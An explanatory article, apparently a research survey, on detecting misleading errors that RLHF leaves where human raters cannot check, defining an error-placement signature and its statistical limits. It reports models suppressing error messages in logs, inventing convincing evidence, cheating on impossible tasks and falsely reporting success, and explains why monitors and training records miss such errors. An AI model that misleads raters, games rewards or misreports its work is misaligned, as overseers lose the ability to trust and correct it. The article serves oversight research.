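# Detecting misleading errors when human raters can no longer check most of what a model produces

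## What the error-placement test compares

In the error-placement test, an evaluator sorts the claims in a model's output by whether the people judging it can check them, then compares how the error rate in each group changed during training. The test looks for a possible effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that rewards a model for outputs people approve. ChatGPT, Llama and many other assistants are trained this way. If people miss certain errors, known as misleading errors, the reward does not remove them and may make them more common.

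### How a reward comes to miss errors

RLHF starts from a model that can already write text. The developer has it answer a large set of prompts. Raters, the people whose judgements of outputs are used to train or score a model, then mark the answers or pick the better of two, usually under a time limit. Asking a person about every answer produced during training would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts. An algorithm then adjusts the language model over many rounds so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. A checkpoint is a version of the language model saved during this process.

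Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study that measured raters' accuracy before and after RLHF. The oracle reward is what the developer wants, such as correctness, and establishing it takes experts with no time limit. The human reward is the verdict a rater reaches in a few minutes. The training reward is an inexpensive automatic imitation of the human reward, and it is the only one used to train the model. It tends to miss whatever the raters miss.

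An answer might give a wrong date and a wrong account of a statistical method. A rater who has a source for the date marks the answer down for that mistake but, knowing no statistics, misses the other. Over thousands of such answers, the reward model learns to penalize wrong dates but not wrong explanations of statistics, so training removes wrong dates.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, calculate how a checker's mistakes affect reward. If a checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, a right answer earns, on average, 1 − *a* − *b* more reward than a wrong one. This difference is close to 1 for claims that a rater checks well. It falls to zero for claims that the rater cannot check, because wrong ones pass as often as right ones, and the reward then carries no information about truth. The survey covers only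 programs and language models acting as checkers, but the same calculation applies to people who give yes-or-no verdicts.

The survey also separates random errors by the checker from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but a model can learn to trigger systematic ones. In one controlled experiment, a checker that wrongly approved answers containing the word "python" left the model with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When a similar flaw occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Tired raters who miss errors at random are therefore less worrying than raters who reliably miss one kind of error.

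Uncheckable errors survive training because the reward carries no information about them. They might also become more common, and limited effort is one possible reason. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluation covers. Each dimension has a true weight w. The agent behaves as if a covered dimension had weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the evaluation and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives behaviour. It treats an uncovered dimension as having weight (1 − λ)w. If one dimension is covered and another is not, w is 1 for both, r is 1 for the covered one, λ is one half, and quality grows as the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the covered dimension and 20% into the other.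 An even split would be best. Wang and Huang draw on a 1991 result by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

That argument depends heavily on the budget being fixed. Training can also make a model more capable overall, in which case errors in the uncovered dimension may fall too, but by less than they could have. The theoretical model predicts that the uncovered dimension gets less of the budget than it would under the ideal split, which is a weaker claim than predicting more errors there than before.

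### Raters who see only part of the work

The most developed theory of the problem comes from Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their raters have partial observations, such as a log or a final answer, that show only some of what the model did. The rater forms a belief about which course of events produced an observation and scores it by the average value of those events under that belief. Let J be the true average value of a policy (a rule for choosing actions, here the trained model), and J_obs the average value as the rater perceives it. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest J_obs, whereas the developer wants the one with the highest J.

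The two quantities come apart through the rater's mistakes. Where a course of events looks better than it is, the rater makes an overestimation error; where it looks worse, an underestimation error. Averaged over everything a policy does,

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation.

A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation and its J_obs are both higher. Such a policy makes things look better than they are and gains reward from doing so. A policy shows overjustification if it lowers the rater's underestimation but also reduces true value, as when an assistant fills the screen with unwanted proof of its work.

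The central theorem takes the truly best policy as the reference. If RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not also top the raters' scores, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because the selected policy has a lower J and a higher J_obs than the reference, so its J_obs − J is larger, which is possible only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound, under which a worse policy can look best only if the rater's error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true value.

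Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs software and whose rater reads the log. After installing graphics drivers, the assistant may try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for computing on its chips, which works half the time. Success is worth 11 in total. A failure with an error message in the log is worth −4, a failure with the message suppressed −5, and stopping after the drivers 1. A rater who sees only the drivers in the log cannot tell whether the assistant stopped there or suppressed a failure. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, they value that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, which is higher than the −4 for a failure with a visible error. Leaving errors in the log is therefore worth 3.5 on average, and the rater also values it at 3.5. Suppressing them is worth 3.0 on average, but the rater values it at 4.5. In simulations with an artificial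 rater, ordinary RLHF led the assistant to suppress errors in all ten training runs.

More suspicion from the rater helps up to a point. With these numbers, training switches to honest logging once the rater puts the chance of a suppressed failure above five in six. But when the installation works only one time in ten, the best course is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a suppressed failure values stopping at −4.4, so RLHF selects an openly logged attempt that is worth −2.5. This is overjustification without inflation, and a search for errors in places raters cannot check would find nothing.

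These are toy problems with a handful of states and one rater, whose preferences never change and whose choices follow their beliefs apart from some noise. Lang and colleagues call the assumption about choices optimistic and expect results to be at least as bad in practice. Their argument also applies to direct preference optimisation, a common variant of RLHF that skips the separate reward model.

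The definition of deceptive inflation does not depend on what the model intends. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast episode about the paper, co-author Emmons tells Filan that the behaviour is like that of a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. He adds that the definition deliberately leaves out any reasoning by the agent about the rater's mind. Trial and error is enough to produce the behaviour, because the reward reinforces whatever happens to give raters a more favourable impression. Likewise, a positive result on the error-placement test is evidence about what training selected for, but leaves open whether the model represents its own errors as errors.

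### The signature

Raters also fail on work they can see in full. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to this case, using the example of a rater who can read every line of an attempted proof but may lack the competence to tell whether it is correct. The error-placement test covers both kinds of failure with one definition. A claim is checkable if a given rater can establish whether it is true with the time, skill and tools allowed, and uncheckable otherwise. The label depends on the rater as well as the claim, so a statement about a drug interaction may be checkable for a pharmacist with a database but not for a student with three minutes.

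Let e_C be the share of checkable claims that are wrong and e_U the share of uncheckable claims that are wrong. The error-placement signature is the change in e_U over training minus the change in e_C:

signature = (e_U after − e_U before) − (e_C after − e_C before).

A positive value means that errors became rarer in the checkable claims relative to the uncheckable ones. This calculation is called a difference in differences. It assumes that the two error rates would have changed by the same number of percentage points if raters had been able to check everything.

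Suppose an evaluator takes 1,000 claims from a model before RLHF and 1,000 from the same model afterwards, both in response to the same prompts. In each set, the ordinary rater can check 700 claims but not the other 300. An auditor knows whether each claim is correct.

| Claims | Number | Wrong before training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 700 | 70 (10%) | 14 (2%) |
| Uncheckable | 300 | 36 (12%) | 60 (20%) |
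| All | 1,000 | 106 (10.6%) | 74 (7.4%) |

The uncheckable rate rose by 8 points and the checkable rate fell by 8, so the signature is 8 − (−8) = 16 points.

Training also reduced the number of wrong claims from 106 to 74, so a developer who tracked total accuracy would count it as a success. Suppose the rater catches every wrong checkable claim and accepts every uncheckable one. The output then looks 93.0% correct before training but is actually 89.4% correct, and after training it looks 98.6% correct but is actually 92.6% correct. The overestimate grows from 3.6 to 6.0 points while apparent quality rises, which meets both conditions for deceptive inflation if the earlier checkpoint is the reference. The false approval rate, the share of wrong claims that the rater accepts as right, rises from 34% (36 of 106) to 81% (60 of 74).

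Half of the 16 points comes from errors that training removed where raters look, and half from errors that it added where they do not. If the uncheckable rate had stayed at 12%, the signature would still have been 8 points and the false approval rate would still have risen, to 36 in 50, with no new errors. Any training on raters with blind spots will tend to produce that much. The 24 additional wrong claims in the uncheckable group are stronger evidence that the reward favoured misleading output, and readers can't tell how many there were if an evaluator publishes only the total.

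Comparing changes in percentage points can also hide a difference between the groups. If the checkable rate fell from 5% to 1% and the uncheckable rate from 20% to 16%, the signature would be zero, even though training had removed four-fifths of the errors in the checkable group and one-fifth in the uncheckable group. Giving all four rates is safer.

### What the calculation needs

The error-placement test compares a model's errors on claims that raters can check with its errors on claims they can't. An evaluator needs enough claims with true labels in both groups, and a checkpoint from before the training.

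The test uses the error rate on the checkable claims, e_C, as its basis for comparison. One error more or less changes e_C by a seventh of a percentage point when there are 700 checkable claims, but by ten points when there are only ten, which is more than the whole change in the example.

A true label is the correct verdict on a claim, known independently of the rater. The rater's own verdicts cannot replace true labels. In the example, the rater finds no errors among the uncheckable claims at either checkpoint, so using those verdicts would give a signature of 8 points however the actual error rate on those claims changed. If training had cut that rate from 12% to 4%, the real signature would be zero.

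Comparing against an earlier checkpoint shows how much the gap in error rates changed during training. In the example, the rates are 18 points apart after training, but they were already 2 points apart before it, and the starting gap could be far wider in other material. Hard claims are also harder to check, so a gap at a single checkpoint proves little. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated checker that wrongly rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

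The test uses the earlier checkpoint as its reference, whereas the theorem uses the truly best policy. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had considered a definition that let people choose any reference, but decided against it because the choice changes so much of what the definition means. Evaluators of real models can't use the truly best policy because nobody can build it. A developer may have the version saved before RLHF, but an outsider with access only to the released model does not.

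## How the comparison fails as models surpass their raters

As people give models work beyond their raters' skill, the checkable group shrinks, and the error-placement test loses its basis for comparison.

### One error in fifty

Suppose the developer in the earlier example builds a stronger model, and people give it harder work. An evaluator again takes 1,000 claims from before RLHF and 1,000 from afterwards, in response to the same prompts. The ordinary rater can now check only 50 claims in each set. Before training, 10% of the checkable claims and 12% of the rest are wrong, as in the first example. After training, the rater finds one error among the 50 and accepts all of the other 950.

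One error in the 50 checkable claims fits with a model that improved everywhere. If its error rate is also 2% on the 950 uncheckable claims, 19 of those are wrong. The same result fits equally well with a model that got worse on the claims the rater can't check, where 285 of the 950 (30%) are wrong.

| Model | Wrong among 50 checkable | Wrong among 950 uncheckable | Wrong in total | Looks correct to the rater | Signature |
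|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 (10%) | 114 (12%) | 119 (11.9%) | 99.5% | |
| After, improved everywhere | 1 (2%) | 19 (2%) | 20 (2.0%) | 99.9% | −2 points |
| After, worse out of sight | 1 (2%) | 285 (30%) | 286 (28.6%) | 99.9% | +26 points |

The last column needs true labels for the 950, since the rater's verdicts would give 8 points for both models.

At this point the test no longer works, so it can't show whether the behaviour has stopped. The model may be placing no errors where raters can't check, as many as before, or far more. A developer might see the evidence of misleading errors fade over several generations of models only because raters could check less of each model's output.

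### How the contrast disappears

The simplest cause is a shortage of checkable claims, which more data can fix. If the rater can check 5% of claims, an evaluator needs 14,000 of them to get back to a checkable group of 700. Sorting that many takes a lot of time, and the next section covers how many are enough. RLHF may add to the shortage by making models produce more claims that the rater can't check. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of assistants before and after RLHF, reports that unverified claims became 55.6% more frequent on one benchmark and 4.2% more frequent on another about politics. These figures don't measure errors, since an unverified claim may be true.

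A large group of checkable claims is little use if it contains almost no errors. The test uses the fall in e_C, the error rate on checkable claims, to estimate how far e_U, the rate on uncheckable claims, would have fallen if raters could check everything. But if e_C starts at 0.2%, it can't fall by more than 0.2 points, however much the model improves. Suppose e_C falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, while e_U falls only from 20% to 18% because of blind spots. The signature would be −1.9 points, which looks like good news, even though full checking would have halved e_U to 10%, 8 points lower. More claims of the same kind would measure both rates more precisely but wouldn't fix this. The evaluator needs checkable claims that are still difficult for the model.

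The claims that raters can still check may also differ in kind from those they can't. When a model writes about specialist subjects, a lay rater can perhaps still check its dates, names and sums. If the developer gives the model a search tool, errors of that kind might fall from 10% to 2% while errors of interpretation stay at 12%. The signature would then be 8 points even though the reward had no flaw. Conversely, better reasoning might reduce errors in the difficult claims but not in the dates, which would hide a real effect. Checking more dates would make the estimate more precise but would not correct either bias.

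Collecting more claims doesn't help estimate e_U if nobody can label the uncheckable ones, whether there are 950 of them or a million. Experts can judge some claims that ordinary raters can't, but as models improve, a growing share may be too hard for experts as well.

Finally, raters may be wrong about what they can check. In a small experiment in *Justified or Just Convincing* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems, some with the model's explanation and some without. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they could also read the explanation. With 152 verdicts in each condition, the difference is about four verdicts, too few to show that explanations do harm. But the explanations didn't make raters more accurate in this experiment, which suggests that reading the working isn't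 the same as checking it.

A rater who wrongly counts claims as checkable can make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a rater does this for ten of 50 claims, and three of those ten are wrong. If the rater approves all three and catches the only other error, the evaluator sees an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 8%.

Measuring what raters can check is safer than asking them what they can check. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable*, sorted false statements about images by giving each one to five volunteers, who had 20 seconds to judge it. An error counted as obvious if at least four volunteers were right, and as elusive if at most two were right, or if three were right but the median response took more than 12 seconds.

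Five raters are few for this purpose. If nobody can detect an error and all five guess between two options, at least four will be right 19% of the time, and the error will count as obvious. With 15 raters and the same 80% threshold, this happens less than 2% of the time. Collecting more verdicts per claim fixes this kind of mis-sorting, provided the evaluator already knows which statements are false.

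### What the training record can reveal

Besides the finished outputs, a developer has a training record of every prompt, answer, reward and change to the model. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a careful reading of this record isn't guaranteed to reveal the hidden errors.

Moya and colleagues study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check replaces the reward model. The check might compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. It gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't. They assume that it accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call accepted errors.

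Suppose the check gives exactly the same verdicts in two worlds, but every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training starts from the same model and uses the same random numbers in both, so the first step has the same prompt, response, verdict and update. The second step therefore starts from the same point, and so on to the end. The two training records are identical, even if they include every weight and gradient.

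A monitor that reads only the record is as likely to raise an alarm in the world with accepted errors as in the world without them. Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For any such monitor and any accepted response, there is a set of facts consistent with the record under which the monitor mislabels that response at least half the time. No adjustment to training that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses, because the errors and the correct responses are swapped under another set of facts consistent with the record.

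Collecting more verdicts from the same check doesn't reduce the problem. An audit, which gives the true label for an accepted response, helps because it rules out every set of facts inconsistent with that label.

The two trained models in the table could have the same weights, make the same 1,000 claims and receive the same verdicts from the rater. The only difference would be how many of the 950 claims were false, 19 in one case and 285 in the other. The developer couldn't tell from the training logs which case was real.

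The proof is about a fixed automatic check, whereas RLHF uses people and a reward model that imitates them. The argument still applies as long as the feedback doesn't depend on whether an accepted response is true, which is the case for claims the rater can't check at all. If the rater had a vague but slightly reliable hunch, the feedback would contain some information about whether the response is true.

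Moya and colleagues also limit the result to guarantees that hold for every possible set of facts. Someone who knows more about the task can rule out some of those sets, and a monitor may then work well in practice.

One experiment demonstrated the effect in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, that had to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the others. After 20 rounds of training, the check accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but 2.2% of those were correct. Accuracy reached 97.2% when the training also used true labels for every accepted response, and 95.2% with labels for a quarter of them. The task made cheating unusually easy, since the prompt supplied the shortcut and the model had learned to use it before the reward training began.

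### Whether optimisation concentrates mistakes where reviewers miss them

The record may not show the errors, but there are arguments about where to expect them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on making later AI systems safe. That research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

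The argument starts with tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model. Because the reward on these tasks is based on people's judgements, the errors that remain will resemble those people fail to notice, and further training may make them even harder to notice. AI research that has passed human review could then contain more errors than human research that has passed the same review.

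They give other reasons to expect trouble. AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as naming a test of scheming "scheming_test.py", which might reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers may be unable to follow some of the arguments, and may rush because there is so much work to check. Combining pieces of evidence that share the same flaws is a separate problem. In most fields, later experiments would expose the errors, but here an error may come to light only after a dangerous model is released.

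The first step is plausible, though Bowkis and colleagues support it mainly with history. They note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They also cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those figures show that models behave badly when a task is too hard for them, but not that the bad behaviour is hard to see. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily.

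Once training has removed the errors reviewers catch, the errors left are, almost by definition, mostly ones they miss. Rewarding a model based on reviewers' judgments doesn't by itself imply that these hidden errors become more common than they were.

The mathematics in Moya and colleagues shows what else is needed. Let p be the share of responses that the check accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. The share that are correct is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 50% to 60% but also raises q from 30% to 50%, the reward goes up while correct responses fall from 35% to 30%. In general, correctness falls whenever

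p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

Accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to how common they already are, so a larger q tends to push q up further. The changes that lead the model to favour correct responses over rejected ones may also favour accepted errors even more. A more confident style might have this effect. The overlap can also work in the opposite direction and hold q down.

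In simulations with a simple artificial model, the outcome depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. When half were wrong, correctness fell throughout training. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell. When 10% were wrong, correctness and reward both improved. A developer whose model begins with few hidden errors may therefore see none of the growth in errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear. Their broader argument still applies, since a high initial share of errors is most likely in research at the limit of human understanding.

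Pang and colleagues tested the weaker claim. They trained three models to answer questions about images, rewarding correct answers, and measured accuracy separately on questions built around obvious errors and questions built around elusive ones.

| Model | Obvious: wrong before → after | Elusive: wrong before → after | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.6% → 23.4% | 72.1% → 55.5% | +9.6 points |
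| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.0% → 17.4% | 62.1% → 41.1% | −4.5 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 46.6% → 19.4% | 67.3% → 43.2% | +3.2 points |

Training made both kinds of error rarer in every model, but it removed a larger proportion of the obvious ones, so elusive errors made up more of what was left. With equal numbers of the two kinds of question, the elusive share of all errors would have grown from 59–65% to about 70%. The signature is negative for one model because its elusive errors started at a higher rate than its obvious ones and fell by more percentage points.

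The reward in these runs came from reference answers, so it penalised hidden errors as reliably as obvious ones. The growing share of hidden errors was therefore not caused by raters' blind spots. Questions that are difficult for people may simply be difficult for models too, so models improve on them more slowly. Bowkis and colleagues predict that the share of hidden errors will grow, but it also grew here without the mechanism they describe.

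Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing the stronger claim. They followed two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through stages of training and asked three other language models to judge the answers with their explanations. The models' accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points, while the judges hardly changed in how well they told right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school arithmetic, the judges accepted some of Tulu's wrong answers when they saw no explanation. When they saw the explanation, they rejected 71.7% of these answers after the model had learned from example answers, but only 60.2% after preference training, the stage most like RLHF.

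Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made wrong answers more fluent and removed the clues that give them away. They may be right, but a more accurate model also gets different questions wrong. If training corrects the easy mistakes, the remaining wrong answers will be harder for judges to recognise even if the model's style hasn't changed. Separating the two explanations would require comparing wrong answers to the same questions before and after training.

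Nobody has measured the last step, the comparison with human research. Human researchers also write for reviewers, so the difference is one of degree. Reviewers who expect AI work to contain hidden errors can give it less weight, which would slow research rather than create false confidence. An assessment misleads them only if they misjudge how much to discount the work.

### The 2024 study and its re-examination

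Wen and colleagues compared wrong answers to the same questions, using human raters, and many researchers have cited the result as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The models had seven billion parameters each, which was small even when the study appeared in 2024, so the study is now mostly of historical interest. It is still the clearest example of how hard the measurement is.

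Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters recruited through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the second task, from the APPS dataset of programming problems, the model wrote a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

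Two of the three training runs were for the reading task. One used a reward model trained on human verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used a reward model trained on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. In the programming run, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This roughly imitated how the students checked programs, since in a pilot study they had tended to write two or three simple tests of their own.

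| Training run | False approval rate before | False approval rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it failed don't affect them. The raters' overall approval rate also rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, although correctness barely improved. The raters were not putting in less effort. On the programming task, they spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the original.

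Some of the reasons were visible in the outputs. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote. They were also harder to read and had fewer of the helper functions that make a fault easy to find. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled raters far less often.

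The researchers also tried to catch the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had detected deliberately planted faults in another model with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. Their probe did little better than guessing on programs written by the model trained with RLHF. A detector that catches planted faults may therefore miss errors that arise in training.

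Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut each story short before giving it to the model. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, and for about 86–88% of questions the answer was no. Neither reward model saw any of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so neither could check an answer against the story.

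Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran the version with the general reward model. With roughly the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the first study. The trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting checkpoint that Wen and colleagues released already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

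In one check, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but brought back the shortened stories and the blind reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it can't be the whole reason the original model got worse, although the article attributes that decline entirely to the missing information. The change of model or the reasoning step must also have mattered, and they didn't have the computing budget to separate the two.

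The re-examination re-ran only one of the three training setups and used no human raters, so it doesn't show how often people would have approved wrong answers from the corrected model. For programming, it found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but it didn't include a corrected run. Chandna and colleagues still think that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, but they object to treating the original experiment as evidence of how strong those incentives are in ordinary training.

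Wen and his co-authors replied that the limits were deliberate. Human raters can't read a long source for every answer either, and earlier studies of human judges had also withheld the full text. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that developers without a large laboratory's computing power may well do the same. They maintain that the misleading was unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

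The reply is somewhat convincing for the reward model, which did resemble a hurried judge, but less so for the model itself. A developer may have to tolerate raters who can't see the whole source, but would have no reason to train a model on questions it lacks the information to answer. The raters' false approvals were real, but it is now doubtful that normal RLHF caused them.

### Why inability looks like misleading

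In the flawed reading experiment, the reward could not reflect whether an answer was right because the text was missing. The same may be true of models that surpass their raters, because the raters lack the skill to judge the answers. In both cases, a model that doesn't know the answer does best by guessing and arguing well for the guess, and the result looks the same as when a model knows the answer and argues for a different one.

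The false approval rate can't distinguish a model that is better at misleading raters from one whose claims are harder to check. Before any RLHF, the rater missed 36 of 106 errors (34%) in the first example and 114 of 119 (96%) in the harder one. The error rate on checkable claims was the same in both examples, as was the error rate on uncheckable claims. The false approval rate rose only because the rater could check fewer claims. An evaluator who compared the two models by this rate would wrongly conclude that the stronger one was much better at misleading people.

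True labels for the 950 claims wouldn't be enough either, because they don't show whether the model could have avoided its errors. If 285 are wrong, the model may have been unable to do better, especially if users have started asking it harder questions. The earlier checkpoint helps because it answered the same prompts and got 114 claims wrong. Lack of ability doesn't easily explain the 171 additional errors, unless training also damaged the model's skills, as training on a narrow set of tasks sometimes does. Without an earlier checkpoint, all 285 errors might be due to lack of ability, and the evaluator would need other evidence that the model could have got those claims right.

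## Testing whether enough contrast remains

Before interpreting where a model's errors fall, an evaluator should work out whether the sample could show a difference. To do this, the evaluator fixes the rater and the time allowed, measures the share of claims this rater can check, counts the errors among them, and calculates the smallest gap detectable in the sample. The evaluator should also set a limit for that gap in advance and report "no test possible" if the gap exceeds it, which is a different result from finding no signature.

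### Measuring the checkable share

The raters in the test should have the same skills, tools and time per answer as the people whose judgements trained the model, because the test is meant to find those people's blind spots. These conditions should stay the same across checkpoints and later models. If an evaluator gives raters three minutes per answer one year and thirty the next, the checkable share may rise even though the newer model's answers are harder to check.

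Counting a claim as checkable whenever raters judge it correctly can produce a false signature. Raters who approve everything are right about every true claim and wrong about every false one, so all the errors would be classed as uncheckable.

Sorting by kind of claim avoids this problem. The evaluator divides claims into kinds, such as dates, sums and interpretations of a statistical test, and gives raters true and false examples of each. A kind counts as checkable only if raters accept at least 80% of the true examples and reject at least 80% of the false ones. Raters who approve everything fail on the false examples, and raters who guess fail on both.

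The share of claims that belong to checkable kinds is an estimate. If ten of 200 sampled claims are of these kinds, the measured share is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the sample reasonably well) runs from 2.4% to 9.0%.

### Counting the errors

In the earlier example with 50 checkable claims, the rater found one error after training, a rate of 2%. That result is consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 10.6%. At the bottom of that range, the chance of seeing at least one error is 2.5%, and at the top, the chance of seeing no more than one is also 2.5%. With 14 errors in 700 claims, also a rate of 2%, the range is 1.1% to 3.3%.

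The change over training, from five errors to one, is just as uncertain. If training had changed nothing, two sets of 50 with six errors between them would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. Even a fall from five errors to zero would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though a fall from six to zero would. So an evaluator who finds fewer than six errors in the checkable group before training can't show that training removed errors where raters look, however well the model does later.

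### The smallest detectable gap

Suppose the evaluator has true labels for all the claims, n_C of them checkable and n_U uncheckable, and that a share p of all the claims is wrong. The smallest gap between the two error rates that the sample can reliably detect is about

2.80 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n_C + 1/n_U) ).

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the two rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if one exists.

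The table assumes 1,000 labelled claims per checkpoint and an average error rate of 15%. The signature combines four error rates, so the smallest signature the sample can detect is √2 times the smallest detectable difference between two rates. The last column uses 8 points because that was the signature in the first example when blind spots preserved old errors but training added no new ones.

| Checkable share | Checkable claims | Smallest gap, one checkpoint | Smallest signature, two checkpoints | Labelled claims per checkpoint to detect 8 points |
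|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 6 points | 9 points | 1,250 |
| 20% | 200 | 8 points | 11 points | 1,950 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 points | 21 points | 6,600 |
| 2% | 20 | 23 points | 32 points | 16,000 |

The test in the last row can't succeed. If 15% of all claims are wrong, the error rate among checkable claims can't be 23 points below the rate among uncheckable ones, because it would have to be negative. Even 20 correct claims out of 20 wouldn't be enough. With a true error rate of 15%, that happens by luck about 4% of the time, and a two-sided 5% test allows only 2.5% in each direction. At this error rate, the evaluator needs 23 checkable claims before a perfect score counts as evidence.

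These figures are approximate, especially in the small groups, and they treat every claim as independent, although claims from the same answer often go wrong together. If 1,000 claims come from 100 answers, ten from each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same answer, they give about as much information about the error rate as 526 independent claims. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints makes the comparison more precise, since some of the variation between prompts cancels out.

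The evaluator should base the limit for reporting "no test possible" on the smallest signature that would change a decision. If that signature is 8 points and the checkable share is 5%, a sample of 1,000 claims per checkpoint would miss it about four times in five, and a developer could easily take the failure to detect it as reassurance. The evaluator should either collect 6,600 claims per checkpoint or report that no test is possible, and should write this rule down before seeing the error rates so that they can't influence it.

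### What remains without labels

All of this assumes true labels for the uncheckable claims. Without them, the uncheckable error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If c is the checkable share, the overall error rate lies between

c × e_C and c × e_C + (1 − c).

The distance between these limits is 1 − c, the uncheckable share. When the rater can check 700 claims in 1,000 and 2% of those are wrong, the overall error rate lies between 1.4% and 31.4%. When the rater can check only 50 and finds one error, the rate lies between 0.1% and 95.1%, before allowing for the uncertainty in that one error.

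The signature is even less certain because it depends on an unknown rate at each checkpoint. When the checkable rate falls from 10% to 2%, the signature could be anywhere from −92 to +108 points.

An evaluator might assume that uncheckable claims are at least as likely to be wrong as checkable ones, since claims that are hard to get right also tend to be hard to check. In the example with 50 checkable claims, this assumption raises the lower limit from 0.1% to 2% but leaves the upper limit at 95.1%. To narrow the range further, the evaluator needs verdicts on a sample of the uncheckable claims, which stronger graders may be able to provide.

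### How much reviewers still read

Software gives the best evidence of how far model output already exceeds what people can check, because companies keep records of code review. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues traditionally read before the code is merged.

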